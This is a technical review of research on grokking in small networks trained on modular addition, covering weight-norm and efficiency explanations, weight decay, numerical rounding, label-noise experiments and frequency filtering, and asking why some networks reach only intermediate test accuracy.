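In this study, the networks that Truong held at the lowest weight norm tested levelled off at about 99% accuracy, slightly short of full generalisation. When they grokked, their effective rank was 46, compared with 48 for networks with a 5% larger norm. By the end of training, the larger-norm networks had fallen to 12, while the 99% group was still at 42. An accuracy of 99% is much closer to full generalisation than 83%, and Truong attributes the shortfall to limited capacity. Still, the late difference in rank suggests that researchers should compare semi-grokked and fully grokked networks long after the jump.

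A long plateau in the internal measure doesn't prove convergence either. With a weight decay of 0.5, some networks kept an effective rank of about 22 well after grokking. Then their weight norm roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4. Truong therefore checks that the final value has stopped changing, and flags runs that are too short to judge. This is a sensible minimum, but the run with 1,532 examples might well have passed such a check midway through its ten-million-epoch plateau.

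Test accuracy can also fall late in training. In anti-grokking, a network that has generalised later loses the rule, even though its dataset is unchanged and its training accuracy stays perfect. According to Truong's summary, Prakash and Martin saw test accuracy collapse to chance when they trained far past generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes this kind of collapse. If training stops halfway through the decline, the final score can match that of a semi-grokked network, and the two can be told apart only by the full test accuracy curve.

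By a strict standard, the 83% run had not converged. Its training loss was still fluctuating, and because every step used the whole training set, a network at a minimum of the total loss should have stopped changing. But AdamW with a fixed learning rate can circle a minimum without settling, so the fluctuation does not prove that the accuracy would have changed with more training.

A more informative test would train two networks on the same 2,000 pairs, one starting from random weights and the other from grokked weights. If both ended with the same middling accuracy and the same total loss, that score would very likely be where training ends. If the grokked network stayed near 100% with a lower loss, the one started from random weights would be paused or trapped, and longer training or added noise could help show which.

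## Does the size of the weights explain it?

The size of a network's weights explains much of the delay before generalisation, but it poorly explains why the improvement would stop halfway. Large starting weights make grokking more likely, and stronger weight decay usually makes generalisation come sooner. But networks can generalise while their weight norm stays level or rises, so generalisation doesn't require a falling norm.

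### Waiting for the weights to shrink

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed the weight-norm explanation in *Omnigrok*. They trained networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test loss at each norm. Training loss is high when the norm is too small for the network to fit the data, and close to zero at every larger norm. Test loss is low only in a middle range, which they call the Goldilocks zone. Above that range, a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on unseen examples.

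A network that starts with a large norm quickly reaches a nearby solution that fits the training data. From there the training loss has almost no slope, and only weight decay keeps moving the weights. If nothing else acts on them, the norm shrinks exponentially, and the wait before generalisation is about

ln(starting norm / suitable norm) / γ,

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait. The starting norm matters less, since a network that starts at eight times the suitable norm waits only three times as long as one that starts at twice that norm.

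Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of another random network from 100 examples. When the starting weights were half their usual size, the network generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. When they were twice their usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little weight decay, and generalised sooner with more. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

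Results from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* follow the same rule closely. The table gives the delay for a four-layer network without attention on addition modulo 97, with three runs per setting, each of up to 400,000 steps. The last column gives the delay that the inverse rule predicts from the delay at 0.0001.

| Weight decay | Runs that reached 99% test accuracy | Average delay in steps | Delay under the inverse rule |
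|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | – | 2,200,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 388,000 | 440,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 | 45,333 | 44,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 25,333 | 22,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 | – (never fitted the training data) | – |

The runs at 0.00001 therefore probably failed because they were too short. The rule works less well for the transformers in the same study. Their average delay rose from 35,333 to 65,333 steps as weight decay increased from 0.5 to 2, then fell to 24,000 steps at a weight decay of 5.

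Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the starting weights to delay generalisation on ordinary tasks, and for handwritten digits they also cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. Addition modulo p needs no such changes. They suggest this is because the suitable weight norm depends on how the network represents the numbers. If the representation is random, the later layers have to store about p² separate pairs, which takes large weights. If it is orderly, they only have to distinguish about p sums, which takes smaller weights, so a normal starting norm is too large.

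*Grokking vs. Learning* provides some support for an explanation based on weight size. Its modular-addition networks began to grok once the researchers multiplied the starting weights by about 0.4 or more, while its networks for the Ising model needed a factor of about 3. On both tasks, the size of the starting weights affected when networks learned the features, but networks that grokked learned the same features as those that generalised without a delay.

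### What happens when the norm stops falling?

The weight-norm explanation depends on the size of the weights, whereas the efficiency explanation depends on the size of the logits for a given weight norm. The two explanations make different predictions for a network whose weight norm has stopped falling while its test accuracy is intermediate.

If the norm itself determines generalisation, it may have stopped falling just above the suitable range. Weight decay lowers the norm, but shrinking the weights eventually raises the training loss, and the two effects could balance before the norm is low enough. Forcing the norm lower or strengthening weight decay should then raise test accuracy. If efficiency determines generalisation instead, both circuits shrink together and accuracy should stay about the same. The ungrokking experiments support the efficiency explanation on this point, because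 the final accuracy hardly depended on weight decay.

A shortage of data could also produce a middling score in the weight-norm account. Liu and colleagues measured test error on handwritten digits at different weight norms and dataset sizes. The range of norms that give a low error narrows as the dataset shrinks and disappears below a certain size. Close to that size, even the best norm may give only a mediocre score. In that case the amount of data limits accuracy, and the measurements do not show what such a network has learned.

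The longest plateaus are also far too long for the weight-norm formula to explain. At each step, AdamW reduces every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice in these experiments, and a weight decay of 1.0, a weight halves in about 700 steps if nothing else acts on it. The DeepMind network with 1,532 training pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs. Even with a learning rate a hundred times smaller, its weights would have had time to halve more than a hundred times, so the training loss must have kept them from shrinking. The norm did drop when the network generalised, but slow shrinkage cannot explain why generalisation took ten million epochs.

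*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* argues for a fixed norm threshold. In five networks of equal width, the typical weight size (root mean square) was between 0.016 and 0.025 when test accuracy reached 99%, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. However, each set-up was run only once. Two transformers that differed only in weight decay generalised at 0.025 and 0.016, whereas a fixed threshold would give the same value for both. Some of that difference could come from measuring only every 2,000 steps. A network that has found the rule can also work with smaller weights, so the low norm may be a result of generalising.

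### A proof for ridge regression

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for the weight-norm explanation. They prove that a linear model trained with weight decay (ridge regression) can fit its training data early, keep a high test error for an arbitrarily long time, and then generalise.

The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of m features and learns from n examples, where n is smaller than m. The examples therefore constrain the weights in at most n of the m possible directions, and gradient descent quickly finds good values there. In the other directions the training data have no effect, so the random starting weights remain. They do no harm on the training examples but spoil the predictions for new inputs. Only weight decay removes them, multiplying them at each step by

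1 − learning rate × weight decay.

The delay is again inversely proportional to weight decay. In the default simulation of Xu and colleagues, with 100 examples and 1,000 features, the theory gives a delay of at least 12,000 steps when weight decay is 0.0001 and at least 120,000 when it is 0.00001.

The theorem guarantees that the test error eventually falls below any chosen level, but only with enough examples. With too few, the same reasoning implies that the error falls late in training but stops partway. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important features and 500 examples, the target depends on all directions equally, and the random starting weights have ten times the squared norm of the target's weights. The test error, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, then changes as follows.

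| Stage | Test error |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11 |
| Training data fitted | 5.5 |
| Starting weights removed by weight decay | 0.5 |

Weight decay removes the random starting weights, but it provides no information about the target in the 500 directions the examples do not cover. With 900 examples, the final error would be 0.1. In this model, the size of the starting weights causes the delay and a lack of data causes the shortfall, without any competition between circuits. The comparison with semi-grokking is loose, because the model's result is measured as error rather than accuracy, and a linear model cannot learn a better representation as a transformer can.

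The simulations in the paper measure how long the starting weights take to disappear, not how complete the learning is. A model counts as having generalised when its error falls below 0.01, but in the default setting the target's mean square is only 0.001, so a model that always answered zero would pass.

### Fixed features first, learned features later

Large starting weights can also delay generalisation, because tiny relative changes to them are enough to fit the training data and the network's internal features barely change. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which makes a prediction for a new input by comparing it with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Later, weak regularisation moves the network away from this state, and the network starts to learn features. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this account to Lyu and colleagues and to Kumar and colleagues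 (both 2024), and apply it to modular addition.

Fixed similarity does not help with modular addition because the network starts with arbitrary symbols for the numbers. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) have the same sum but no number in common, so before training the network represents them as no more similar than (3, 5) and (4, 9). This is why, in the proof by Mohamadi and colleagues, networks early in training need a fixed share of all pairs. The share needed later in training shrinks as p grows, roughly in proportion to 1/p^(1/3) for the usual version of the task.

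Their experiments fit this account. The network's measure of similarity hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed a great deal. Smaller starting weights reduced the gap between training and test accuracy and eventually removed it. The weight-norm explanation also predicts this, so varying the starting weights cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Multiplying the network's outputs by a constant is a better test, because it helps the network fit the data without changing its features, while leaving the weight norm the same. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues varied the output scale and found support for the feature-learning account.

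This account explains when a network improves. It does not predict partial accuracy, but it allows it in two ways. First, the starting features might already be somewhat useful, but accuracy would then be partial from early on, and the proof for modular addition makes this unlikely when training data are scarce. Second, feature learning might begin late and remain incomplete. That would look like semi-grokking, but the account does not explain why feature learning would stop. The proof for the later stage only gives conditions under which the error is small, and does not describe networks that fail to meet them.

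### Generalisation without a falling norm

Power and colleagues found that some networks generalise late without weight decay, and so did Gromov. Liu and colleagues also saw this in a network trained on 200 examples to predict a property of molecules. When the starting weights were three times their usual size and there was no weight decay, the test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. They conclude that something else in training must have a regularising effect.

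The clearest example of a rising norm comes from the distillation study by Singh and colleagues, in which students of a grokked teacher generalised from 20% of the pairs without weight decay. The teacher had learned the task with p = 113, while the students learned it with p = 107. Networks without a teacher failed at 20% with or without weight decay, but the students generalised better with weight decay than without it.

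The same study contains a case of temporary partial generalisation. A network that had grokked the task with p = 113 continued training on a small share of the pairs for p = 107. It reached about 92% on the new task and jumped to 100% only after about 28,000 steps. Singh and colleagues report that norms rose in all their experiments, which would mean a network can leave such a plateau without its norm falling. But the norm curves they plot come from the distilled students, so the evidence for this run is weak.

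A rising norm contradicts the claim that the norm must fall to a threshold, but not the efficiency explanation, because a network can become more efficient while its norm grows. If the norm rises by half and the logits triple, the network produces logits twice as large per unit of norm. Without weight decay, cross-entropy always favours larger logits, so the norm tends to rise whichever circuit the network uses. The efficiency explanation then needs some other pressure towards the more efficient circuit, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself provides it.

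Their reply has theoretical support. Mohamadi and colleagues cite work showing that, for some types of network, gradient descent keeps increasing the margin after the network answers every training example correctly. The margin is the correct logit's lead over the highest wrong logit, relative to the size of the weights, so it is very close to efficiency as measured on the training examples. This would give the generalising circuit an advantage even without weight decay.

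However, the results depend on the training method. According to work cited by Mohamadi and colleagues, Adam and AdamW favour solutions in which the largest single weight is small, but these solutions don't necessarily have a small overall norm. For example, a circuit with 100 weights of size 1 has a larger overall norm than a circuit with a single weight of size 5 (10 against 5), but its largest weight is smaller. Which circuit counts as more efficient depends on the measure. This matters for the DeepMind results because Varma and colleagues trained with AdamW but measured efficiency by the overall norm.

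### Can rounding errors stop a run halfway?

Without weight decay, training can also stop for a numerical reason. Computers usually store each number in a network with about seven significant digits, so 1 + 0.00000001 becomes exactly 1. Softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. When the correct answer's logit is far enough above the others, the wrong answers' terms are too small to change the sum, so the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The training signal from that example almost vanishes, although in exact arithmetic the loss could still fall.

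Xu and colleagues credit *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto and colleagues, 2025) with showing that these rounding errors are why networks without regularisation often fail to grok. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by keeping the logits small enough for training to continue. Singh and colleagues agree, and trained with StableMax, a replacement for softmax from the same paper. Instead of e^x, StableMax uses x + 1 for a logit x of zero or more, and 1/(1 − x) for a negative one. These values grow and shrink much more slowly. The table compares the losses for one example with 113 possible answers, where all the wrong logits are equal.

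| Correct logit | Each wrong logit | Softmax loss, as computed | StableMax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 1.12 | 2.60 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.005 | 1.41 |
| 15 | −15 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 30 | −30 | 0 | 0.11 |

In principle, rounding could freeze a network at an intermediate test accuracy. The halt depends on the logits for training examples, where both circuits give the correct answers. A network without weight decay could therefore reach very large logits while the memorising circuit still determines the answers for many unseen pairs. Nothing would then shrink the logits or strengthen the rule, so test accuracy would stay the same.

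This is unlikely to have happened in the DeepMind sweep. Those networks had a weight decay of 1.0, so if the training signal had disappeared, the weights would have shrunk immediately and the signal would have returned. The training loss of the 83% run also kept fluctuating, so that network had not frozen. Rounding is equally unlikely to explain the failures at 20% of the data in the distillation study, because those networks trained with StableMax.

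A simple test for a network that stays at a middling score without weight decay would be to continue training from the same weights with StableMax. If accuracy then rose, rounding had probably stopped the run. Singh and colleagues used StableMax to speed up grokking but did not run this test. Storing numbers with about 16 digits would be a weaker test, since it only raises the lead at which the signal disappears.

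### When does weight decay take effect?

Weight decay can influence generalisation long before the norm falls. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs at different points on the plateau, then restored it and recorded when each network generalised. They used three tasks: deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even, finding the parity of three relevant digits among 50 binary digits, and addition modulo 67. They followed 239,260 altered copies of 70 runs.

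One network on the first task fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,600. Changing the weight decay before about epoch 5,000 made it generalise earlier or later, with no consistent pattern. From then on, more weight decay made it generalise earlier, less made it generalise later, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was still at chance when this pattern appeared.

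These results support the idea that regularisation sets the pace of generalisation, but not the idea that the norm has to fall first. On this task, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau and began to fall steadily only around the time the test loss improved. Lin and Wang explain that weight decay kept shrinking the weights while the updates from the training loss enlarged them by about the same amount. The weights could therefore keep changing while their norm stayed nearly constant. On the other two tasks, the norm fell more clearly before the networks generalised.

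Penalties on measures other than the ordinary weight norm can also bring generalisation forward. Lin and Wang repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97 with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours networks with many weights near zero, and strengthening it again led to earlier generalisation. They took this set-up from Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who found that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can cause grokking when those properties suit the task, even if the ordinary norm does not fall.

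The same method could help interpret plateaus at intermediate accuracy. If briefly increasing weight decay made a network at 60% accuracy reach 100% sooner, and larger increases had larger effects, the network was probably still moving towards the rule. If accuracy returned to 60% after every change, the plateau would look more like a stable end state. Lin and Wang could not test this because they selected runs with a single, fairly sharp rise.

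That selection may have removed cases of semi-grokking. For the first task, they trained 1,000 networks for 10,000 epochs each, and only 177 ended with a test accuracy of at least 95%. Of these, 105 also had a long plateau followed by a quick rise, and the main analysis used the first 30. Test accuracy had to climb from 55% to 75% in under 1,000 epochs, so a network that paused for long at 60% would have been excluded. For the task with 50 binary digits, where any dip in accuracy between 60% and 99% excluded a run, only 24 of 508 networks qualified.

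The paper does not report the final accuracy of the other 823 networks. The task has two possible answers, so a network that had learned nothing would score about 50%, and these networks could have finished anywhere from there to just under 95%. Some may have generalised partly, and others may have needed more than 10,000 epochs.

The failed runs in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* are similarly hard to interpret, because the study counts every run below 99% accuracy as a failure. Its example run stayed at 19.9% on the plateau, which the paper calls near chance, but chance is about 1%. Memorisation alone can explain this score, because the network adds its representations of a and b and so gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). A failed run at 20% may therefore have learned nothing about addition beyond this built-in symmetry, while one at 60% would be a candidate for semi-grokking.

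Lin and Wang's 1,000 networks are small enough for others to retrain. Plotting every final accuracy would show whether the 823 cluster near 50% or spread over the whole range, and training those with intermediate accuracy for longer would show how many improve further.

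## Can a network learn the whole rule and still answer only some questions correctly?

It can, at least when some of its training answers are wrong. Researchers have trained networks on addition tables with deliberate errors, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them. Some of these networks did badly on unseen pairs but scored almost perfectly once the researchers filtered most of the memorised content out of their weights. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorised content overrode it on many unseen pairs. Nobody appears to have tested whether this also happens in semi-grokked networks, whose training answers are all correct.

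### Learning a rule from a table with errors

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. They replaced a share of the training labels (the answers attached to the examples) with random ones. On these examples, a network that applies the rule gives the true sum, while one that has memorised them gives the wrong label. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples therefore measures memorisation, and accuracy on unseen pairs measures how well the network applies the rule.

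The experiments used training sets containing 10% to 90% of the table, with up to 90% of the labels wrong and several kinds of regularisation. Doshi and colleagues distinguish six outcomes.

| Outcome | Mislabelled training examples | Unseen pairs | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Network gives the wrong labels | Correct | No regularisation |
| Partial inversion | Network gives the true sum for some | Correct | Moderate weight decay |
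| Full inversion | Network gives the true sum for nearly all | Correct | Strong weight decay |
| Memorisation | Network gives the wrong labels | Near chance | Little data or very many wrong labels |
| Forgetting | Near chance | Near chance, after earlier success | Extreme weight decay |
| Confusion | Network memorises only some | Poor | Strong dropout |

"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. A weight decay of 15 produced full inversion in a network trained on half the table with 35% of its training labels wrong. The network first grokked and fitted every label, then unlearned the wrong ones, so its training accuracy dropped to about 65% while its test accuracy stayed at 100%.

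Other methods also favoured the rule. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. This disrupts memorised answers but not the rule, because several neurons carry each frequency. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence.

The logits for mislabelled examples show this competition, with one peak at the true sum and another at the wrong label. Without weight decay, the wrong label's peak was higher. The two were about equal at a weight decay of 5, and the true sum's peak was much higher at 15. So even when the network gave the wrong label, it had also computed the right answer.

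Doshi and colleagues could partly assign the two behaviours to different neurons. They scored each neuron by how closely its weights follow a single wave:

score = Σ size⁴ / (Σ size²)²,

where the sums run over the sizes of the waves that make up the weights. A neuron whose weights spread evenly over n waves scores 1/n. In a network that had learned both the rule and the wrong labels, the neurons formed a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy on the wrong labels and left test accuracy high. Removing the highest-scoring ones first lowered test accuracy, while the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. In a partial-inversion network, this second procedure even made it reproduce more wrong labels, as one would expect if the rule had been outvoting the memorised answers.

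In all these coexistence and inversion runs, the network already did well on unseen pairs, so it failed to follow the rule only on the mislabelled examples. The study reveals little about middling scores, because it classifies every network with at least 90% training accuracy and less than 90% test accuracy as memorising.

### Frequency filtering

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) looked for a hidden rule in networks that do badly on unseen pairs. They used addition modulo 113 and trained on half the table, about 6,380 pairs. Their two-layer networks had between 17 and 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs, by default with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.1 and a single seed. Most neurons were ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero.

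These networks also grokked, and did so sooner when fewer labels were wrong. Once a network was wide enough to memorise every label, making it wider never lowered its test accuracy and often improved it. But when many labels were wrong, test accuracy could still be low at the end of training.

Each neuron has three lists of 113 weights, one for the possible values of a, one for b and one for the possible answers. Frequency filtering changes these lists after training, in the following steps.

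1. Write the neuron's answer weights as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers is exactly equal to a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies.
2. Find the frequency with the largest wave.
3. Keep only the wave at this frequency in the answer weights, and the waves at the same frequency in the weights for a and b.
4. Do this for every neuron, reassemble the network and measure its accuracy without further training.

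The discarded waves form a second network, which Liu and Lu test separately.

The method works because the trigonometric algorithm needs only one frequency per neuron, whereas memorised answers follow no regular pattern. Suppose a neuron's answer weights combine a wave for the rule with a spike that favours one memorised answer. The spike consists of equally large waves at all 56 frequencies, so keeping only the rule's frequency preserves the rule's wave but just 2/113 (less than 2%) of the spike's height.

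When 80% of the labels were wrong, the unfiltered networks seemed not to have learned the rule, but filtering raised their test accuracy to near perfect. The network made from the discarded waves still reproduced many of the wrong labels and did poorly on unseen pairs. Liu and Lu plot these results against network width. They give exact figures for a transformer, in which they kept the 20 strongest frequencies in the last layer only.

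| Transformer | Correct training labels | Wrong training labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

Filtering cut the error rate on unseen pairs by a little under half. The transformer still reproduced over a third of the wrong labels, far above chance, so the filter had not removed all the memorised content. What was left may also have caused the remaining errors on unseen pairs, or the transformer's rule may have been incomplete.

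Liu and Lu designed the filter with the solution in mind, but it selects only a frequency and leaves the positions of the waves unchanged, so it does not supply the rule itself. For the network to add two numbers, a neuron's three waves must be aligned, meaning that the shifts for a and b add up to the shift for the answer. If the shifts were random, the neurons' contributions to the correct answer would cancel out. Liu and Lu found that the waves were approximately aligned, although less precisely when more labels were wrong.

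In a second intervention, which did not require choosing a frequency, they replaced the ReLU units after training with units that square their input, or with mirror-image ReLU units that respond only to negative inputs. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. They suggest that the rule uses the weights symmetrically and so survives the change, whereas memorisation depends on each unit's exact response.

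### Why a network can learn from mostly wrong labels

With 80% wrong labels, only about 1,280 of the training pairs have the correct answer, fewer than in the smallest training set of the DeepMind sweep. The network can still learn the rule because the wrong labels are spread evenly across the other answers. Among training pairs whose true sum is 50, for example, about 20% are labelled 50, while each of the other 112 answers appears on about 0.7%. The correct answer is therefore 28 times as common as any particular wrong one.

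Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive how this affects the early stage of training, while the weights are still small. The average push towards the rule is proportional to

1 − share of wrong labels,

while random labels add a disturbance that averages to zero. At 80%, the push is a fifth as strong but still points in the same direction. In their experiments with 10% wrong labels, the neurons that developed a single frequency grew almost entirely because of the correctly labelled examples.

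Liu and Lu found that networks memorised wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first epochs. This also happened on handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels. After one epoch, the network reproduced 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones, but after two epochs it reproduced 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues explain this for addition by looking at pairs that share a number. Such pairs, like (3, 5) and (3, 9), have different sums, so their correct labels never match. Random labels sometimes match, and then a training step that helps the network memorise one example also helps with the other.

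### How memorised answers outvote the rule

Memorising a wrong label also affects the network's answers for unseen pairs. To store a wrong answer for (3, 5), the network has to change weights that it also uses for every other pair containing 3 or 5, such as (3, 9). Each memorised label slightly disturbs many other answers, and with 5,100 wrong labels the disturbances add up.

The next calculation shows how this can produce a middling score. It assumes that the rule is complete and gives the correct answer's logit the same lead over the other 112 on every unseen pair. It also assumes that memorisation adds independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of zero to each answer's logit. The network is right whenever the correct answer still has the highest logit.

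| Rule's lead, in standard deviations of the disturbance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 6 | 99.9% |

A network with a relative lead of 3 answers about two thirds of unseen pairs correctly, although it applies the rule equally well to all of them. Halving the disturbance doubles the relative lead to 6 and raises accuracy to 99.9% without changing the rule. Real disturbances may not be independent or normally distributed, but a filter that removes most of them could have a similarly large effect on accuracy.

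This also helps to explain why Liu and Lu's networks with squaring units stopped improving at a certain test accuracy, however wide they were. Filtering raised their accuracy above that level, so at least part of the shortfall came from memorised content in the output rather than failure to learn the rule.

### Why removing neurons recovers less

Liu and Lu also tried to separate the rule from memorisation by removing some neurons. They ranked the neurons and kept however many of the top-ranked ones gave the best accuracy on a separate set of pairs. One ranking used the wave score from Doshi and colleagues. The other used each neuron's strength, which is the largest contribution it could make to the logits. Measuring strength requires no knowledge of the rule.

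Both rankings improved test accuracy on addition, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than frequency filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards helped further, but not as much as filtering the whole network. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread over many neurons that also store memorised answers. Removing such a neuron therefore removes part of the rule, while keeping it retains some memorised answers.

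The pruning results of Doshi and colleagues are compatible with this. Their coexistence network already had a test accuracy near 100%, so pruning could barely improve it. Pruning showed that the network didn't need its memorising neurons to perform well on the test set, but showing this is easier than recovering a rule from a network that appears to have failed.

Frequency filtering has limits too. The filtered network and the network of discarded waves do not add up to the original, because each neuron responds non-linearly to the sum of its inputs. The method also works only if researchers know the form of the rule. In modular multiplication, the weights do not follow simple waves when the numbers are in their usual order. Selecting neurons by strength brought a noticeable improvement there, but selecting them by wave score did not.

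Image classification has no simple rule to look for, so researchers use a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal signals as input. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that networks trained on wrong labels generalise poorly, but a probe on their middle layers is much more accurate. Editing the last layer's weights to match a probe transfers the improvement to the network itself.

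A successful probe is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than frequency filtering, because researchers use labelled examples to build a probe but not a frequency filter. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested networks trained only on correct labels, and found that probes built from wrong labels reproduced those labels better than the networks did. Since the networks had never seen the wrong labels, the probes must have supplied that information.

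### Would a semi-grokked network hide a complete rule?

The curves can look alike, since a network trained on many wrong labels may also fit its training set early and improve on unseen pairs late and only partly. But this network memorises for a different reason, which is that the rule's answer to a mislabelled example doesn't match the label, so only memorisation can reduce the loss there. If the rule becomes stronger, the memorised answer must also become stronger to outweigh it, which keeps the two roughly balanced over a wide range of conditions.

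In semi-grokking, the rule fits every training example, so the network doesn't need to keep memorised answers. Weight decay can remove them even when keeping them would fit the training labels better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with some wrong labels learned the rule and kept those labels under a small amount of weight decay, but dropped them under five times as much. When all the labels are correct, memorised answers should be even easier to remove, unless they are about as efficient as the rule.

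He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe this removal in a network trained on correct labels. They trained it on three quarters of the table for addition modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2. While the network memorised, all the frequencies in each neuron grew at different rates, which produced a distorted version of the trigonometric solution. At this stage, the network answered the training pairs and their mirror images correctly but failed on all other pairs. Weight decay then filtered out the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and test loss fell sharply.

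For semi-grokking, the removal would have to stop early, which the efficiency explanation allows near the critical dataset size. A complete but outweighed rule is therefore a version of the mixture of two circuits that Varma and colleagues propose. Their simple model assumes that the rule is complete, since its generalising circuit gives the right answer for every pair. The label-noise experiments make this assumption more plausible by showing that a real network can contain a nearly complete rule and still score badly. They do not show that a balance between the two circuits can last without wrong labels, and the small number of semi-grokked runs in the DeepMind sweep suggests that such a balance is much rarer without them.

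Liu and Lu filtered some networks trained only on correct labels, and test accuracy generally rose, most clearly in large networks. The networks that improved must have scored below 100% beforehand, but Liu and Lu do not identify any as having a middling score. The training sets were also three times the size of the largest in the DeepMind sweep, so one would expect these networks to generalise fully in the end. Liu and Lu note that grokking is late and slow at a weight decay of 0.1, so some of the networks may not have finished generalising. The result therefore does not settle whether semi-grokked networks have learned the whole rule.

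### The decisive test

A direct test would filter a network that has semi-grokked and measure its accuracy on unseen pairs. For the run that ended at 83%, there are three possible results:

- If accuracy rises to nearly 100%, the network had learned the whole rule and memorised answers were outvoting it.
- If accuracy stays near 83% although the filter has removed the memorised answers, the rule itself is probably incomplete.
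- If accuracy rises only partway, as in Liu and Lu's transformer, both causes may be at work, or the filter may have missed some of the memorised content.

Researchers could check whether the filter has worked by measuring accuracy on the training pairs. A filtered network with an incomplete rule should start to make mistakes on those too, because it can no longer rely on stored answers. If it still gets every training pair right but misses many unseen ones, some memorisation remains.

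The semi-grokked networks are transformers, so the filter would have to act on more than the last layer. Keeping too few frequencies makes the correct answer's lead over its neighbours very small, while keeping too many lets memorised content through. Researchers should choose the number of frequencies on one set of unseen pairs and measure accuracy on another, or they might pick a filter that scores best only by chance.

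Researchers would also need to filter networks of the same type that were trained on equally small datasets but have not generalised at all. He and colleagues found a distorted trigonometric solution even in a memorising network, so filtering might improve those networks too. If filtering also raised a network from chance to nearly 100%, a hidden rule alone could not explain why only some runs reach a middling score. The strength of the memorised answers would also have to differ between runs.

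Varma and colleagues already have most of what such a test requires. Their measure of circuit strength separates the trigonometric part of a network's logits from the rest, and they could build a first version of the filter by scoring that part alone on unseen pairs. If they kept the final weights of their semi-grokked runs, they would not need to retrain those networks.

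## Can a network learn only part of the rule?

Networks can learn a rule that works for some inputs and fails for others. The clearest case comes from transformers that combine two facts to answer a question. Late in training, they learn to combine familiar facts in new ways, but they keep failing on facts that never appeared in any combination during training. Small addition networks can also learn part of a rule if their training pairs don't determine every relation between the numbers. For modular addition with p = 113, the training sets that led to semi-grokking probably contain enough information to determine the whole rule, so an incomplete rule would need some other cause.

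### How training pairs fix a representation

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains generalisation by how a network represents numbers internally. The paper's main model learns ordinary addition, without remainders. It gives each number a learned position, which in the simplest version is a point on a line. To add two numbers, it sums their positions and passes the total to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer.

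Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. The decoder has to give the same answer for both. If it always gives different answers for different totals, the positions must satisfy

position(0) + position(4) = position(1) + position(3).

Together, such equations can imply others. The network answers an unseen pair correctly if the equations imply that the pair's total equals that of a training pair with the same sum.

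A small example with the numbers 0 to 5 shows how this can lead to partial accuracy. There are 21 different pairs, counting (a, b) and (b, a) as one. Let the training set contain these 14:

0+0, 0+1, 0+2, 1+1, 0+3, 0+4, 1+3, 0+5, 1+5, 2+4, 2+5, 3+5, 4+5, 5+5

Every possible answer appears, but only 2, 4 and 6 appear twice, so there are three equations. If 0 is at position 0 and 1 is at position 1, the equations put 2 at position 2. They also space 3, 4 and 5 one step apart, but don't determine the position of 3. Suppose training puts 3 at position 4, so that the six numbers are at positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The seven unseen pairs then give the following results.

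| Unseen pair | Total of the positions | Training pair with the same total | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 6 | 0 + 5 | 5, correct |
| 2 + 3 | 6 | 0 + 5 | 5, correct |
| 4 + 4 | 10 | 3 + 5 | 8, correct |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 0 + 3 | 3, wrong |
| 3 + 3 | 8 | 2 + 5 | 7, wrong |
| 1 + 2 | 3 | None | A guess |
| 3 + 4 | 9 | None | A guess |

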